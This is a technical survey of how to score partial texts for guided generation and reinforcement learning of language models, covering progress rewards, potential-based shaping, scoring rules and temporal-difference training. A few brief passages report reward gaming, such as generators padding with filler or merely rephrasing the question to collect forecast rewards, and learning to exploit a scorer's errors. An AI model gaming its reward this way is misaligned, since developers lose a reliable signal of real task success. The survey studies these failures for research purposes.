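During training, a developer may care more about how much the latest step improved a draft than about how good the draft is. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score each step by its *progress*, the probability of success after the step minus the probability before it. They reject a step's correctness as the target because a generator may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on the way to an answer.

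They also reject the plain forecast, because it mixes a step's contribution with the quality of the draft it started from. In their example, one step lowers a strong draft's chance of success by 0.05 and another raises a weaker draft's chance by 0.20. A search that ranks drafts by forecast and can keep only two retains the harmful step and drops the weaker draft.

Measuring progress requires some generator to finish the text, and Setlur and colleagues recommend a separate one, which they call the *prover*. The original generator's own progress adds no information beyond the final reward, because standard reinforcement learning already computes it from the outcomes. No step seems to matter if the prover is so strong that it succeeds from any prefix, or so weak that it always fails.

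One way to make a prover is to sample K completions and keep a successful one if there is any, which turns a pass rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. If two drafts have pass rates of 0.08 and 0.02, the gap between them is 0.06. It widens to 0.21 with K = 4 but shrinks to less than 0.01 with K = 256, because both drafts almost always succeed. In the paper's searches, K = 4 did better than either 2 or 32. Searches that combined progress with a forecast were more than 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an outcome-trained scorer. Training with progress rewards needed one-fifth to one-sixth as many samples as training on outcome rewards alone.

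Progress is the difference between two forecasts, so none of this is evidence against using them. But if the true probabilities before and after a step are 0.80 and 0.83, an error of 0.05 in either score can make the improvement look like a loss.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding differences between scores has an older justification. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning without changing which behaviour is best. Zhang, Shan and colleagues build on their result. Choose any function of the current state, called the *potential*, and give each step

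extra reward = potential after the step − potential before it.

(The general formula also allows for discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) For text, the prefix score can serve as the potential, with the potential of every finished text set to 0. Over a whole text, the extra rewards add up to minus the starting potential, because the intermediate potentials cancel. The total is therefore the final reward minus the starting potential, which is the same for every answer to the prompt. So the generator that earns the most without the extra rewards also earns the most with them.

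This argument holds even when the scores are inaccurate. The badly wrong scores from the previous section were 0.5 at the start, 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B. With these scores, a passing text that begins with A gets −0.2 for its first token and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the rest. A passing text that begins with B gets 0.2 for its first token and 0.3 for the rest. Both total 0.5, as they would with the true values.

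Accuracy does affect how fast the generator learns. The true values credit A with 0.3 immediately. The wrong scores penalise A at first and offset the penalty only at the end, so the generator needs many complete texts to learn that A is the better start.

The guarantee applies to the best possible generator, and real training stops before reaching it. It also requires keeping the final reward. Zhang, Shan and colleagues use the logarithm of their prefix score as the potential, and they train some generators without checking answers against a reference. In that case the intermediate rewards add up to the logarithm of the scorer's own final score, so the generator learns to maximise that score, including its errors. Guided generation also lacks the guarantee, because the scores act directly on the text and no later learning can correct them. With scores of 0.3 and 0.7, the basic rule begins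 70% of its texts with B.

Rewarding the scores themselves, instead of their differences, loses the guarantee even when the scores are exact. If every prefix after A scores 0.8, a generator can increase its total reward by adding filler. Setlur and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded a strong prover's forecasts and got generators that only rephrased the question.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that progress measured under any generator can serve as an optimal reward for steps, whereas using forecasts themselves as the reward can lead to worse results. They also prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This assumes that the training data cover the situations the new generator will reach. That is a strong assumption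 for language because every new prefix is a different situation.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer will pass a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens in solutions from twelve open models. Experts found a mistake in 3.5% of the solutions with a correct final answer on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. On two harder problem sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the rates were 32.2% and 51.8%.

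*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found very few such cases on 500 MATH problems. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference, whereas ProcessBench used human experts. It also tested different models. Either difference could explain the gap, so no single rate applies to all mathematical work.

The same team found many more cases when the task was to judge which of two responses was better. A model can get half of these right by guessing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team judged whether a critique was flawed by how well it matched one written by a person.

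Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many a model also gave. The best models gave only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, both correctly preferred the same set of advertisements. The o3 model pointed out that the other set exceeded a 100-character limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini cited emoji and formatting.

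These results matter for prefix scores because language models like these often supply the final judgment. A judge that relies on formatting may match human judgments on ordinary responses but misjudge texts that a generator has learned to format well.

### Choosing the judge

Even a perfect forecast of a flawed judge's verdicts reproduces the judge's mistakes. In the toy case, suppose a quarter of the passing texts that begin with A reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and none of those that begin with B do. Without steering, 10% of all texts pass despite faulty reasoning. Guidance with exact values makes every passing text twice as common, so that share rises to 20%. The forecasts are already exact, so more training on the same verdicts wouldn't fix this.

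If a stricter judge passes only texts with sound reasoning, the values become 0.6 after A and 0.2 after B. The basic rule then begins with A 75% of the time, and full guidance never produces a text with faulty reasoning. Because the final judgment now accounts for merit, the prefix score can remain a forecast.

The stricter judge also needs a rule for repaired mistakes. If any wrong step means a fail, the value just after a wrong step is 0, and the forecast agrees with the judgment of the step. If a repaired solution can pass, the value in the opening example is 0.9. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about what standard the finished text should meet.

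Experiments by Lightman and colleagues give some support to changing the verdict. They trained one set of outcome-supervised scorers on answer checks and another on verdicts from their large process-supervised scorer, which could fail a solution even if its answer was right. The second set selected right answers more often. Scorers trained on the large scorer's labels for individual steps did better still, so step labels may help in training even when the aim is to predict a verdict.

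However, judging whether reasoning is sound is much harder than judging a final answer. Although the experts who marked ProcessBench could consult reference solutions, Zheng and colleagues still discarded about 30% of the solutions being marked, mainly because no three experts out of five could agree.

### Who finishes the text

The values in the toy case assume that the base generator produces the rest of the text. Once the scores steer generation, the rest of the text depends on them as well as on the base generator.

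Let V be the exact value of the current prefix and V′ the value of the next one. The basic rule multiplies the base probability of each next token by V′ ÷ V. The average next value under guidance is therefore the base generator's average of V′ × V′ ÷ V. Because V′ averages V under the base generator, the average of V′² is V² + Var, where Var is the variance of V′. Dividing by V gives

average next value under guidance = V + Var ÷ V.

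In the toy case, V is 0.5 and the variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so the average rises to 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68. Every score is exact, but a developer who looked only at guided texts would find that the next score was on average 36% higher than the current one, and might wrongly conclude that the scorer was too pessimistic at the start. Because a variance can't be negative, guidance by exact values never lowers the average.

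The 0.68 figure is the real pass rate if guidance stops after the first token. If guidance continues and one more token decides the verdict, the variance of the value is 0.16 after either A or B. The average value then rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 1 after A, and from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 1 after B. Every text passes, including those that scored 0.2 after the first token. The scores look badly calibrated on these texts, although they are the correct pass probabilities for the base generator.

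Forecasts of the guided generator's own results would be 1 after both A and B, so they would steer no better than the constant scorer, which let B begin too many of the passing texts.

The average score drifts under guidance, but the average of 1 ÷ score doesn't. In the toy case it starts at 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and after the first token it is still 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. It stays the same because the basic rule multiplies each probability by the new score, and dividing by that score cancels it. For learned scores that are all positive, this average stays constant exactly when the scores satisfy the martingale condition under the base generator. A developer can therefore check the condition on guided texts too, as long as the guidance follows the basic rule exactly.

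For some uses, a single completion from the base generator is the wrong reference. If a program samples four completions of each draft and submits one that passes, it succeeds 99.8% of the time from A and 59% of the time from B. A score of 0.2 would then be a poor guide to whether to keep B.

In reinforcement learning, the generator changes during training, so a score that was accurate at the start can become outdated. Nikulkov points out that scores learned from a fixed collection of texts rest on the assumption that the rest of a response will resemble those texts. In Nikulkov's tests, a shift away from those texts reduced the accuracy of intermediate scores no more than that of final scores, and a scorer left unchanged throughout training still worked as a value estimator.

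## Training on final outcomes: scoring rules and temporal-difference targets

A developer can train a forecaster on finished texts and their verdicts. The base generator writes many texts without steering, the judge passes or fails each one, and every prefix of a text gets that text's verdict as its label. In the toy case, about 500 of 1,000 texts begin with the prefix A, with 400 labelled 1 and 100 labelled 0. The scorer should output the average of these labels, 0.8, even though no single text has that label. Whether it learns to do so depends on the *loss*, the penalty that training minimises.

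### Why the loss must be a proper scoring rule

Suppose 70% of the texts that continue from some prefix pass. A scorer that outputs s for this prefix pays, on average,

squared error: 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = (s − 0.7)² + 0.21

log loss: −0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln(1 − s)

absolute error: 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s = 0.7 − 0.4s.

The squared error is lowest at s = 0.7. The slope of the log loss is (s − 0.7) ÷ (s(1 − s)), which is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the log loss is also lowest at 0.7. The absolute error keeps falling until s reaches 1.

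| Score | Squared error | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Squared error and log loss are therefore proper scoring rules, but absolute error isn't. Minimizing absolute error gives the median label, which is 1 whenever more than half the texts pass. In the toy case, A would score 1 and B would score 0. That ranking is correct, but the basic rule of guided generation would then never begin a text with B, so it would lose the one in five passing texts that start with B.

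A proper loss can still produce miscalibrated scores if the texts are weighted wrongly. Some developers average the loss over each text's prefixes so that long texts don't dominate training. Suppose that after the prefix A, passing texts are 100 tokens long and failing texts are 200. Each passing text then has twice the weight of a failing one at A, so the score that minimizes the loss there is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 0.2) = 0.89 instead of the true pass rate of 0.8. Giving every prefix the same weight avoids this.

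### Squared error and log loss near 0 and 1

Of the two proper losses, log loss is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If a prefix has a true chance of 0.01 and the scorer gives 0.001, the squared error is only 0.000081 above its minimum, the same excess as for an estimate of 0.491 when the truth is 0.5. The log loss is 0.014 above its minimum in the first case and 0.00016 in the second, almost ninety times less. Log loss therefore gives the larger penalty to the error that distorts guided generation more. Guided generation multiplies by the score, so the first error makes the generator choose a token about ten times too rarely, while the second has little effect.

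Log loss also corrects confident mistakes faster than squared error does. A network usually produces an unbounded number, which a logistic function converts into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.999 and the text fails, the gradient that lowers the unbounded number has a size of 0.999 under log loss and 0.002 under squared error. But a few wrong labels can have a large influence under log loss. If a faulty checker rejects a good text with a score of 0.999, the log loss is 6.9, whereas the squared error can't exceed 1.

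Log loss has less experimental support than this reasoning suggests. *TPPO* compared two scorers trained on the final labels of the same generator's texts. It used rollouts to estimate whether the value rose or fell between points in a response. The scorer trained with squared error got the direction right 50.5% of the time, and the one trained with log loss 50.7%, when guessing would get 50%. In one maths answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the estimated chance of success by 0.992, but the score from a standard scorer rose by 0.036.

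One reason for such poor results is that single tokens usually have small effects. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that when a step's effect is spread over m tokens, detecting one token's share takes about m² times as many samples. If a ten-token step raises a value of about 0.5 by 0.3, the rise is twice its standard error with about 22 rollouts before the step and 22 after it. For a single token that raises the value by 0.03, reaching the same ratio takes about 2,200 rollouts before and 2,200 after.

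*TPPO* did slightly better by changing how the scorer builds its output. In the toy case, the odds of passing start at 1 to 1. A begins 80% of passing texts and 20% of failing ones, so writing A multiplies the odds by 4, which gives a probability of 0.8. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the *TPPO* scorer outputs one increment for each token, adds up the increments so far and converts the sum into a probability. Trained on final labels with log loss, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time. Using it in reinforcement learning raised average scores on maths tests by 7.0 and 8.4 points for two models, so getting the direction right even slightly more often may be useful.

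### Learning from the next prediction

The final label is an unbiased target, but it is noisy because it depends on chance in how the rest of the text turns out. *Temporal-difference learning* uses the next prediction as the target instead. Sutton (1988) introduced it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* with the example of a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises its forecasts for days like Monday. Direct training, also known as *Monte Carlo* training, waits until Saturday, then raises those forecasts if it rains and lowers them if it doesn't.

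The two methods are closely related because the final error is a sum of changes in the prediction. For a passing text that begins with A in the toy case, these changes are the credits of 0.3 and 0.2. Direct training corrects the starting score by their whole sum, 0.5. Sutton's method, in its purest form, corrects it only by the first change, which is the *temporal-difference error*:

temporal-difference error = next score − current score.

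The average of this error over the base generator's next tokens is the current score × (step ratio − 1). This average is zero at every prefix exactly when the martingale condition holds, so training that drives it to zero at every prefix removes violations. For the filler-token scorer, the average error is 0.8 × (0.625 − 1) = −0.3 after A and 0.3 after B. These would cancel if they were pooled, so the average has to be taken at each prefix separately. A single nonzero error is not a violation, because even exact values move by 0.3 at the first token, up for A and down for B.

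A learned estimate can be a better training target than the real outcome. Sutton gives the example of a board-game position that long experience has shown to win only 10% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there to the bad one, and wins anyway. Training on the final outcome labels the new position a win, but temporal-difference training gives it a target of 0.1, which is more accurate because the win was luck.

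Sutton tested the idea on a random walk along five positions. Each walk starts in the middle and steps left or right with equal probability until it leaves the row, and the learner predicts whether it will leave on the right. From left to right, the true chances are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. A setting called λ (lambda) mixes the two kinds of target, from 0 for the next prediction alone to 1 for the final outcome alone. When the learners trained on sets of ten walks, repeating each set until the predictions stopped changing, the error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. Training on final outcomes fits the ten walks best, but it also fits their chance variation. When the learners saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because pure temporal-difference training (λ = 0) passes information back only one step at a time.

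### Where the saving comes from

Temporal-difference training needs less data than direct estimation when different histories lead to the same situation. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, imagine a shop testing 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click all go to the same checkout page, where only a few buy. Direct estimation uses the share of each version's visitors who buy, which may be only a handful of people. The temporal-difference estimate multiplies each version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which can be estimated from the visitors to all 100 versions.

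Cheikhi and Russo prove that, with enough data, the ratio of the temporal-difference method's squared error to that of training on final outcomes equals a coefficient between 0 and 1. For each situation that can follow the one being scored, some share of all the sequences that reach it came through the one being scored. The coefficient is a weighted average of these shares. If it is 1/100, the temporal-difference method's squared error is a hundred times smaller. If different paths never meet, the coefficient is 1 and the two methods give the same estimates.

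Maystre and colleagues adapt one of their examples to classification. A sequence passes through several layers, each with W possible states, and is equally likely to move to any state in the next layer. After the last layer, it is equally likely to pass or fail. With W = 5 and 1,000 sequences, about 200 start in any given state. Direct training averages their 200 final verdicts, so its expected squared error is 0.25 ÷ 200 = 0.00125. Sequences from all five starting states mix in the second layer, so temporal-difference training effectively uses all 1,000 verdicts, and its squared error is about 0.25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00025. In general, the error is W times smaller with temporal-difference training than with direct training.

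The gain can be larger for the difference between two scores, which is what we need to give credit to a step. In a simulation with W = 5 and 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found that squared error was up to 100 times smaller for differences and about 5 times smaller for individual scores. Two scores that depend on the same later estimates share the errors in those estimates, and the shared errors cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

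Text doesn't fit this picture well because a prefix contains its whole past, so two different prefixes can never lead to the same later prefix. Cheikhi and Russo note that if the checkout state also recorded which page the visitor had come from, the two methods would behave alike. They would also behave alike for a scorer that stored a separate number for every prefix. On text, the gain has to come from a neural network that treats different prefixes as similar, for example two solutions that reach the same equation by different routes. The theory doesn't establish how often networks do this, or whether the prefixes they treat as similar have the same prospects.

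### The temporal-consistency loss

Maystre and colleagues built a loss for neural networks based on temporal consistency, their name for the martingale condition applied to the probability of each class. Their baseline trains directly with log loss, using the final label as the target for every prefix. The simplest version of their loss keeps the label as the target for the complete text, but the target for each shorter prefix is the scorer's own prediction for the next prefix. Log loss works with these fractional targets, and the score that minimizes it for a prefix is the average of that prefix's targets.

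The general version, TC-λ, computes the targets backwards from the end of each text:

target for the complete text = final label

target for an earlier prefix = λ × target for the next prefix + (1 − λ) × score of the next prefix.

Take a passing text of three tokens, whose prefixes currently score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

| λ | Target after one token | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
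| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is direct training. The program treats the targets as fixed numbers while it adjusts the scores, because training could otherwise also reduce the disagreement by pulling a later, better-informed score back towards an earlier one. Computing the targets adds almost no time, since the scorer already produces the scores for all prefixes in one pass.

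Maystre and colleagues prove that repeating this process converges if the scorer stores a separate number for each of a finite set of states. At λ = 0, it converges to the outcome probabilities calculated from how often each state leads to each other state in the data. These approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so the evidence for using the loss on language models is experimental.

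### Results on classifying text

They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model to classify four kinds of text from their first few tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy with direct training, then with TC-λ.

| Texts | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts, 23 topics | 30.5, 33.7 | 65.5, 68.3 | 81.1, 81.8 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 groups | 27.7, 33.4 | 40.1, 44.7 | 89.0, 88.5 |
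| Film reviews, good or bad | 63.5, 64.7 | 74.7, 75.7 | 94.4, 94.9 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 80.0, 81.4 | 92.6, 93.0 | 94.8, 95.0 |

TC-λ did better in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the gains were mostly larger for short prefixes, where the final label is noisiest. On the medical abstracts, direct training needed a model about ten times larger to match it. The log loss on new texts also improved at almost every length. This is better evidence that the forecasts improved, because accuracy only measures whether the most likely class is right.

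Both methods depended on training with prefixes. A model trained only on complete abstracts classified four-token prefixes with 16.7% accuracy, barely better than the 16.0% from always choosing the most common topic. Training a separate model for each prefix length beat TC-λ on newsgroup posts at 16 tokens, with 47.3% accuracy, but did worse on the other short prefixes.

### Results on maths solutions

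In a test closer to guided generation, Maystre and colleagues trained scorers on solutions to grade-school maths problems. A model with 500 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. They kept one right and one wrong solution per problem and trained the same model to predict which was which. After only eight tokens, the TC-λ scorer ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one almost 70% of the time, clearly more often than the direct scorer. Starting twice as many solutions and finishing only the half that scored better after ten tokens gave the same accuracy with 23% to 33% fewer tokens.

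These scorers rank drafts well, but their scores aren't forecasts of the generator's success, because the training set keeps one right and one wrong solution per problem, which makes every problem look equally hard. Suppose the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1, and a prefix has a true value of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Balancing the training set divides the prefix's odds by 9, so the scorer learns a value of 0.31. A developer who knows the problem's pass rate can correct this by multiplying the learned odds by 9. Otherwise it is safer to train on right and wrong solutions in the proportions the generator produces.

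Balancing the training set also changes the distribution over which the scorer learns to be consistent. The targets average over the next tokens in the training texts. If the generator usually succeeds, tokens that lead toward failure are more common in those texts than in its own output. The scores can therefore satisfy the martingale condition on the training set and still rise predictably on text sampled from the generator.

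### TDRM

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies temporal-difference training to process reward models. Its data label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. Correct steps earn a reward between 1 and 2, and incorrect steps between −10 and 0, depending on length. The target for a step is the sum of the rewards for n steps, starting with that step, plus a discounted score from n steps ahead. The method limits this total to between 0 and 1 and trains the scorer on it with log loss.

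With these settings, the scorer learns something between the correctness of a step and the correctness of the next few, instead of a forecast of the final judgment. A correct step's reward is at least 1, so when n = 1 its target is 1 whatever the next score is. The next score can affect an incorrect step's target only if the penalty is smaller than 1. When n = 3, one heavily penalised step also lowers the targets of the two steps before it to 0.

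Zhang, Cai and colleagues report an average temporal-difference error of 0.174, compared with 0.281 for a scorer trained on the step labels alone. They average the absolute errors, so the figure measures how smooth the scores are. In the toy case, exact values would have an average error of 0.3 at the first token, and a constant score would have 0. A lower number could therefore mean that the scorer is more consistent or that it is less sensitive to new tokens.

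The downstream results are a fairer test. When choosing the best of 1,024 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, a TDRM scorer with n = 1 picked a correct answer 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for training on step labels and 54.8% for training on outcomes. With n = 2 and n = 3, TDRM got 56.2% and 56.8%, so most of its lead over step labels depended on using n = 1. In tree search, which unlike this selection task uses scores for unfinished drafts, the gain was as high as 23.7%.

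For reinforcement learning, they combined the score (weighted 0.2) with the checker's verdict (weighted 0.8). This raised a seven-billion-parameter maths model's average on five tests to 47.6%, compared with 44.9% when using the verdict alone. With the score alone, the model fell to 27.5%, below the 31.5% it had before training, and three of the other seven models also got worse. The algorithm used only the score just before the last step of each solution, so these gains are only weak evidence about scores for early drafts.

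### How temporal-difference training goes wrong

In temporal-difference training, a wrong prediction becomes a wrong target for the prefixes before it. Suppose a network can't distinguish A from B once the filler follows, and scores both 0.5. Direct training still teaches it 0.8 for A, because 80% of those texts pass. Pure temporal-difference training teaches it 0.5, the score after the filler. The change after A is no longer predictable, but only because training has replaced the correct score with the incorrect one. With λ = 0.9, the average target for A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. If the filler lasts a hundred tokens and the network scores all of them 0.5, the target is 0.5 to four decimal places.

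Sutton described a similar failure in the board game. If the bad position always leads to a win when the player arrives from the new position, its usual 10% chance of winning is the wrong target for the new position. A text prefix contains the information needed to avoid this mistake, but a network may not use it. Temporal-difference training saves data by treating different histories as similar, which can also spread this kind of error.

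The final label can also have too little weight to keep the scores accurate. In TC-λ, its direct weight at a prefix is λ raised to the number of remaining tokens. The medical abstracts had a median length of 270 tokens and the chosen λ was 0.95, so the label's weight at the start of a median-length abstract is about one in a million. The early scores then depend on a long chain of later scores, which have to become accurate first. If training stops too soon, the scores may be consistent with one another but still predict the verdict inaccurately, like the earlier scores of 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B.

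This problem gets worse with length. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, calculate that the final reward keeps 40% of its weight over 8,192 tokens only if λ is about 0.999888. Using this value to assign credit from the scores clearly improved training compared with λ = 1. They always trained the scorer on final labels, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixed target would produce better scores. They add that several earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with much lower values, which give the final reward almost no weight. Those studies therefore don't show whether a value just below 1 is better.

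Both kinds of training also share a weakness: their labels and next tokens come from whichever generator wrote the training texts. Suppose a developer trains on texts from a steered model that begins with A 80% of the time and then continues like the base generator. The scores for A and B are still 0.8 and 0.2, but the starting score becomes 0.68, the pass rate when guidance stops after the first token. Under the base generator, the average next score is 0.5, so the step ratio is 0.5/0.68, or about 0.74. The scores are therefore consistent for the steered model that produced the data, but not for the base generator that guided generation starts from.

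Venkatraman and colleagues suggest training the scorer on texts from several generators so that it adapts better when the generator changes, but they haven't tested this on language models. For guided generation, other generators can supply unusual prefixes, including ones that guidance is likely to reach, but the base generator should write the completions that determine the labels. Otherwise the score is an average over several generators' chances of success.

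### When direct training is the better choice

Training directly on final verdicts is safer when verdicts are easy to obtain. More rollouts from each prefix make its average label less noisy, while the errors that temporal-difference targets copy from other predictions can remain no matter how many texts the developer collects. Rohatgi and colleagues trained the scorers for most of their guided-generation experiments directly on rollouts, which they describe as the common approach.

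Training directly on the final outcome is also preferable when the level of the score matters, as it does for a safety threshold, and when the network is small or the outputs are very long. In these cases, temporal-difference targets can spread a mistake about one kind of prefix to much earlier prefixes. In reinforcement learning, if each token's credit is the final reward minus the current score, a poor score makes learning noisier but doesn't bias it. Venkatraman and colleagues chose direct targets and this form of credit partly for that reason.

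Temporal-difference targets are most useful when verdicts are expensive or passes are rare. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) analyzes the second situation theoretically. Suppose a text must get through four stages, with a 10% chance at each, so that one in 10,000 passes. A thousand complete texts will usually contain no pass, and training directly on their verdicts will produce a score near 0. If the developer also has a thousand drafts that start at each later stage, they can estimate each of the four rates to within about 10% of its true value, and their product to within about 20%. This works only if the chance of getting through a stage doesn't depend on how the draft reached it.

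Many developers will want a mixture of direct and temporal-difference targets. Nikulkov, for instance, adds terms for both to the usual loss for training a reward model. The best λ on the medical abstracts depended on the length of the prefix. Maystre and colleagues chose their λ for accuracy on complete texts, and a value chosen that way may not suit short prefixes. A better test is the log loss against final verdicts on new, unsteered texts, measured separately at each prefix length. The temporal-difference error can't replace this test, because a constant score keeps that error at zero until the verdict arrives.

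## Getting prefix scores from reward models trained on whole answers

A checker's verdict can label every prefix of a text, but reward models for qualities such as helpfulness learn from comparisons of finished answers. The training loss determines whether their scores for partial answers are meaningful.

### What pairs of finished answers can teach

The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability with the logistic function, σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)), and the penalty for each pair is

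loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer).

This is the log loss for a forecast of which answer people will prefer. If they prefer passing texts to failing ones 88% of the time, the average loss is lowest when passing texts score 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss.

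The constant does no harm when guided generation multiplies each token's base probability by exp(score), because it changes every candidate's weight by the same factor. But it matters to a developer who wants one threshold for all prompts, because a score of 3 could belong to a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another.

When a reward model is trained on whole answers, the loss doesn't include its scores before the last token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can minimise the loss while giving prefixes any scores. In their example, the model gives 0 to every prefix and the right score to the finished answer. A generator guided by this model would write exactly like the base generator until the last token.

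The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network might still learn something useful about partial answers. Nikulkov's near-chance results on half-finished answers suggest that it usually doesn't. In an ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the score typically jumped by about 3 points from one token to the next, and a 3-point lead between two finished answers means a 95% chance of winning the comparison.

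### Scoring only complete segments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that ordinary reward models work well on drafts that stop in the right places. They let the base generator write until its uncertainty about the next token is high, which tends to happen where a new phrase or idea begins. The reward model then scores the draft. If the score reaches a threshold, the program keeps the new segment. Otherwise, it keeps the segment with a probability that shrinks as the shortfall grows, and if the segment is rejected, the generator writes a new one.

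On pairs of dialogue responses, reward models were nearly as accurate on drafts cut this way as on full responses, and the drafts' scores correlated more strongly with the final scores than did the scores of drafts cut at fixed lengths. This is compatible with Nikulkov's results, because a cut at the midpoint often splits a phrase, and a reward model trained only on finished answers may score text more reliably when it at least looks finished.

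Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model approximates the value function at these points, but their measurements don't establish that. Ranking accuracy and correlation would stay the same if every half-length draft scored 5 points too low. They also find that longer prefixes score higher on average, so they raise the threshold as the text grows. Exact values followed along the base generator's own texts would have the same average at every length. Part of the rise could come from comparing different texts, because only long responses have long prefixes, but any average rise within the same set of texts violates the martingale condition.

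The method steers generation reasonably well. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it took 76 minutes to write 100 responses, while writing twenty complete responses to each prompt and keeping the best took 235 minutes. GPT-4 also rated its responses higher, 6.28 out of 10 against 5.80. In a test with another model, ending segments at full stops gave slightly higher ratings than using uncertainty to choose where to end them, but needed about 55% more calls to the generator. This supports the idea that complete segments matter, however the program finds them.

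### Training on preferences between prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' own remedy is to train on prefixes directly. They cut both answers in a pair after the same number of tokens and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two beginnings, for every length. This assumes that the better answer also has the better beginning, which will be false for many pairs. But the errors average out with unlimited data, and they prove that σ(score of one prefix − score of another) then becomes the probability that an answer with the first prefix beats an answer with the second.

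In the toy case, suppose every pair contains one passing and one failing text. Pairs with a passing text from A and a failing one from B have a relative frequency of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the reverse has a relative frequency of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A therefore wins against B 16 times as often as it loses, and its score should be ln 16, or about 2.77, higher than B's. The odds of passing are 4 to 1 after A and 1 to 4 after B, which also differ by a factor of 16. With data like this, the prefix score is the logarithm of the odds of passing, plus an unknown constant.

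So prefix preferences can teach something close to a forecast, but it has to be used carefully. Multiplying the base probabilities by exp(score) would make 94% of texts begin with A instead of the correct 80%. Converting the scores to probabilities with the logistic function and multiplying by those instead would give 80% if the constant were 0. If the constant were 1, the converted scores would be 0.92 and 0.40, and only 69% of texts would begin with A.

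The constant can also change with length, because the loss compares only prefixes of equal length. A rise in the score from one token to the next therefore has no definite meaning, and training doesn't encourage the scores to satisfy the martingale condition. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that each length defines its own ideal generator, so the guided generator doesn't match any one of them.

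A year later, most of the same team published a theorem that counts against their earlier method. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, consider a data set with four answers to one prompt. The best answer and two poor ones share a beginning, A, and a good answer begins with B. People prefer the best answer to the good one, and the good one to each of the poor ones. A wins one comparison and loses two, so training makes σ(A's score − B's score) equal to 1/3. A therefore scores 0.69 lower than B, although the best answer begins with A.

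Part of this objection is about data, since the ranking depends on how often the collection contains poor continuations of A, which the base generator might rarely write. But a second theorem in the paper applies even to exact forecasts. Suppose the base generator finishes one prefix with a reward of 6 or −6, equally often, and always finishes another with a reward of 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so an exact forecast is higher for the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the best answer.

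Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the generator will choose later. The first prefix would earn 0 on average if guidance stopped after this step, but 6 with perfect guidance to the end.

Their alternative, FaRMA, scores each prefix by its best possible completion. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and a penalty that moves each prefix's score towards the highest score among the prefixes one token longer. The model scores every possible next token in one pass, so finding the highest score takes little compute.

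Exact scores of this kind would be equal for A and B, because both can still lead to a pass. Exact scores in conditional reward modelling have the same weakness. Taking the highest of many learned scores also tends to select an overestimate. If 1,000 tokens were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.32 too high.

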